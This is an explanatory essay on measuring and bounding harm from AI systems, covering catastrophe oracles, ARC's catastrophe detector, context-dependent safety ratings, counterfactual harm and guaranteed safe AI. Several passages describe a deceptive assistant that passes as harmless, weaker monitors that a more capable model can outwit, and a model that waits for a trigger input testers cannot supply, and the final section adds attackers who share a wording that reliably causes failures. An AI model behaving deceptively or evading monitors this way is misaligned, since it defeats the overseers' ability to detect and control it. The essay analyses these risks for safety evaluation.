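Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, bases a training method on such a line. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. During training, an oracle, for instance a human reviewer, looks at records of what the system observed and did, and labels each one catastrophic or not. A record counts as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning we have a right to expect the system to handle them. Once deployed,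 the system cannot consult the oracle because there is no time for a review.

Because the oracle can also judge invented records, the developer could in principle search all possible situations before release for those in which the system acts catastrophically, and train the system on them until none remain. This search is far too large to complete, so Christiano suggests training a second system to look for such situations, though he doesn't think this would be enough by itself.

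This method doesn't require the developer to know how often each situation arises. The developer still has to describe the inputs, but only by specifying which observations are plausible. This simplifies the task when the frequency is uncertain by a factor of 10, but practical versions of the method may lose that advantage. *Online Learning 2*, a follow-up that sets out conditions under which a system can learn to avoid catastrophes, still requires the distribution of inputs and acknowledges that this could be difficult to know.

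Christiano also assumes that some way of acting never leads to a catastrophe, whatever the world does. A reader's comment on the essay points out that this is a strong assumption. If the oracle judges only by results, the world could produce a disaster whatever the system does, so no system could pass. The oracle would have to judge whether it was knowable that the action would cause something terrible. That makes the task possible, but it requires the oracle to have a good understanding of the consequences of actions.

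The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* relies on a similar judge, which it calls a catastrophe detector. Its example is an AI engineering assistant M that receives a project description x and suggests an action M(x). The detector C returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1)

for project descriptions drawn from a given distribution. The detector has to have a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe, and a useful assistant must be able to work while almost never triggering it.

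Nobody knows how to build such a detector yet. The Center's default plan is to have a weaker but trusted AI system examine each action. The weaker system would get more time than M, question M about the purpose of each part of an action, run its own experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand. The Center says this could fail if M is much more capable, because M may find catastrophic actions that the weaker system has no chance of recognising. It could also fail, the Center says, because the weaker system may raise false alarms, much as image classifiers mislabel pictures altered to fool them.

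Suppose an assistant that only pretends to be harmless suggests a catastrophic action once in a million requests, and the detector catches one in 100 of these suggestions. The measured rate is then one in 100 million. This is 100 times too low to serve as a guarantee, but it may still be enough to expose the deception, because a harmless assistant would have a measured rate close to zero. If the detector also raises a false alarm once in ten million requests, the measured rate is 1.1 in ten million for the deceptive assistant and 1.0 in ten million for the harmless one, so the two look almost the same.

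The Alignment Research Center gave lower priority to work on better detectors because it thinks researchers are more likely to fail at estimating tiny probabilities than at finding a definition of catastrophe whose probability is worth estimating. It offers little evidence for this judgement. It hopes to improve imperfect detectors by distinguishing actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that M chose because they look harmless.

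People may also agree less about catastrophes than this approach suggests. Christiano's example of a catastrophe is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The Center, which Christiano founded, says that a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would be undesirable but not catastrophic, and gives the destruction of all life on Earth as an example of a catastrophe. Nearly everyone would accept that example. But reviewers can agree that an outcome is terrible without knowing which of a billion daily answers make it more likely, which is what the detector has to decide.

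### The weights in a plain failure rate

When a developer refuses to estimate harm and publishes only a failure rate, customers who use that rate to choose a system still make an implicit assumption about harm. In the invented deployment, picking A because it fails less often is right only if catastrophic stakes are below the break-even value of about 890,000. Counting failures equally sets those stakes at 1. Because the assumption is unstated, nobody can check or correct it.

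Dalrymple and colleagues make the same argument for models of the world. Every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and writing the beliefs down lets other people examine them.

This is a good reason to publish weights, but published weights can still be inaccurate. A failure rate can be correct as a count even if it is a poor guide to harm. B's expected harm of 0.03, however, may look exact when the true figure could be as high as about 1.9. Reporting a separate failure rate for each class avoids much of this problem, because readers can apply their own weights.

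### The same answer for different people

The discussion so far has treated stakes as a property of the request. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge can assess the safety of an answer without knowing who asked. They used Reddit posts to write questions about health and personal finance that anyone might ask, and had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer them. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

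OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer twice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for the person in a profile.

| User's vulnerability | Typical score without profile | Typical score with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, financial advice | 5 | about 5 |
| Medium, health advice | 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

For the most vulnerable users, the rating fell from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe" with all three models and in both subjects. A generic rating was slightly too cautious for the least vulnerable.

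Users might solve this by describing their situation in the question. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most relevant, rather than those users said they would be most likely to mention, made no significant difference, probably because the two lists largely overlapped.

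The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the researchers did not check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings. The scale is also a ranking, so a fall from 5 to 3 can't be converted into an amount of harm. The direction of the gaps is still plausible. For example, advice to put spare cash into shares is reasonable for someone with savings but risky for someone who may need the money for next month's rent.

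Multiplying average stakes by the failure rate can give the wrong expected harm, because the user's situation can affect both the stakes and whether the answer is a failure. Suppose that 100 people send the same question and get the same answer. The answer suits 90 of them, for whom a bad answer would have done a harm of 1. It is wrong for the other ten and does each a harm of 100. The average stakes are 10.9 and the failure rate is 10%, so their product is 1.09 per request, but the true expected harm is 10. A developer who assigns stakes based on the question's text alone would underestimate the harm by a factor of about nine, and more tests with the same text wouldn't reveal the error.

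Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reject the assumption that safety belongs to the model. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. For example, an email asking someone to review an invoice may be honest or fraudulent depending on a link that the sender adds after the model has drafted it.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, so a blanket rule is unhelpful. Cullen is right about requests at the extremes. Complete instructions for making a pathogen more contagious are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so a developer can give a request for them a high weight without knowing who sent it. But the right weight for the invoice or the paracetamol question depends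 almost entirely on context.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe a related split between two professions. Safety engineers traditionally assess a system for the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads, speeds and weather conditions. Researchers working on the most advanced AI models usually consider dangers that go beyond any one application, such as a model evading human control.

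Expected harm depends on where a model is used, but the information needed to estimate it can come from more than one organisation. The company that trains the model can measure how often it fails on each kind of request. A hospital that installs the model knows its patients, how often each kind of question comes up, and whether a pharmacist checks the answers. If the company publishes its failure rates by kind of request, the hospital can combine them with its own estimates of how common each kind is and how much harm a failure would do. When a company offers the same model to the general public, nobody provides those estimates, so the company's promises about harm will be much less certain.

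### Harm compared with what?

The objection also mentioned what people could have done without the system. The simplest measure of harm compares a person's condition before and after. Philosophers and computer scientists more often compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the two methods can give different results.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a formula for the second method. Someone first chooses a default action, such as giving no treatment. If U is the person's wellbeing after the actual action and U₀ what it would have been after the default, the expected harm is

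E[max(0, U₀ − U)].

People who would have done worse under the default add zero to the harm. Their gains are counted separately as benefit, and benefit minus harm equals the overall change in expected wellbeing.

In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so counting survivors doesn't distinguish them. The first treatment kills nobody who would have lived, so its harm is 0. The second kills 20%, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its harm is 0.1. Its benefit is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both.

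A developer can't calculate such a number from trial results alone, because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. Survival rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with it are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2. Narrowing that range requires knowing how the treatment works. Likewise, even a large experiment that showed fewer deaths among a chatbot's users would not reveal how many of the remaining deaths the chatbot had caused.

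*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below this level and worse than an alternative outcome. The paper calls the harm strict if the alternative action would not have led to an even worse outcome.

In the main example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, but its design allows the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over. It steers into the safety fence instead, injuring him. If Bob's wellbeing is 1 when he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the other car, a before-and-after comparison gives a harm of 0.5. The formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of zero if the default action is to do nothing, because doing nothing would have left Bob worse off.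 Beckers and colleagues take being unhurt as the default level of wellbeing, and find that the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him.

Bob argues that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right and alerting him counts as one of the options, the harm is strict. If alerting him is the default action in the formula, the harm is 0.5 again. More data about the crash would not settle which options to include. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage of their definition, because it shows what the parties disagree about.

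Beckers and colleagues' definition also deals with harm that would have happened anyway. In a standard example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. If we simply compare this with what would have happened otherwise, the heart attack did no harm. A developer relies on the same reasoning when it claims to add no risk because competitors will release equally dangerous models anyway. Beckers and colleagues avoid this reasoning by tracing which event actually caused the death.

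Counterfactual harm is easiest to limit when the alternative to using the AI is obvious. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers an AI system that gives a human expert a shortlist of possible answers. The alternative is the expert working alone, so harm occurs only if the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. The paper's method looks for settings that keep the expected harm below a chosen limit. A general chatbot has no obvious alternative, since its users might otherwise have asked a doctor, searched the web or done nothing.

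### Guarantees about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to write the missing description down in full. Their "guaranteed safe AI" approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, for instance how many accidents of a given size society will tolerate in a year. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or gives an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

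One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification would require it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins, and the world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. They admit that other cases are much harder. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person and their surroundings.

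Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, raised the relocation objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), saying of this approach that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would prefer developers to spend the time listing specific threats and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem. He also thought that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson (2024) similarly argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that any guarantee would apply only to a simplified picture of the world.

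*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, answers both objections. It accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but says that the model can be incomplete as long as everything in it is true. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is vague, but it is enough to prove that nothing will boil. For the DNA machine, it would be enough to check whether any of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, and to reject the sequence if one could, without predicting the course of an infection. Such a rule would also block some useful gene therapies. In use, a monitor would compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a more cautious system if they differ.

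Dickson had also accused supporters of promising zero failure rates. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied in a comment that the goal of the approach is a limit on the probability of failure, which can be above zero.

Cautious assumptions are a good answer when their drawbacks are acceptable. The developer in the earlier calculation could take the top of the range for the catastrophic class and promise 1.9 instead of 0.01. That promise would probably hold, but it would be 190 times weaker. For the DNA machine, caution means rejecting some therapies, which seems acceptable.

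Very small probabilities are more of a problem. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that is proven safe in the model then stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

Even a perfect proof therefore can't support a failure limit below the error rate of the world model. To promise at most two catastrophic failures in 10¹¹ requests, a developer would need a world model that is wrong less often than that. Showing this by observation alone would take about 150 billion requests without an error, which is the testing problem the proof was supposed to avoid. A well-established physical law can justify enough confidence in a model of a power grid, but no comparable law describes what people do with advice. The reply to critics concedes this and recommends the approach for power grids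 and supply chains but not for chatbots.

### When someone chooses the occasion

All of these calculations assume that the system doesn't change the share of each request. Dalrymple and colleagues give a mild counterexample. A self-driving car may complete a million test miles safely, but human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. The test result would then no longer apply, although the car is the same.

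Attackers change the mix of requests on purpose. The Alignment Research Center warns that users may put more resources than the developer did into searching for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour. Model B normally has one catastrophic failure every hundred days. Suppose someone posts online a wording that always makes it fail this way, and ten people a day send it. B now has ten catastrophic failures a day, and its expected harm rises from 0.03 to about 10 per request, the same as A's, although its behaviour on each individual request is unchanged. B would still pass the evaluation on 67,000 requests from the tilted measure, unless that wording were among them.

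The system itself could also choose when to fail. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler argues that a very intelligent system with some influence on the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions, if it wanted to. Such a system could behave well on all but a few occasions. The Center describes a deceptive system that waits for a particular input, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve eventually. Testers who don't have the solution can't include that input in a test, however much weight they give to high-stakes requests. The Center hopes to develop estimates that account for everything the system knows about its future inputs, but it has no method yet.

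One kind of bound holds whoever chooses the requests. Expected harm is an average of s(x)·f(x), the stakes of each request times the probability of failure on it, and an average can't exceed its largest value:

Σ P(x)·s(x)·f(x) ≤ max s(x)·f(x).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how common any request is. But if B always fails on even one catastrophic request, the bound is 10⁹, which is useless. More testing on average requests wouldn't lower it. The developer would have to limit what any one answer can do, for example by withholding permissions or requiring a person to approve dangerous actions. If this reliably kept the harm of every failure to 1,000 or less, expected harm could not exceed 1,000 per request even if attackers chose all the requests. That limit is still far above B's average of 0.03, but it rules out the catastrophes. This approach assumes that the system can be stopped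 safely. The Alignment Research Center notes that blocking an action in a high-stakes situation might itself be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative.
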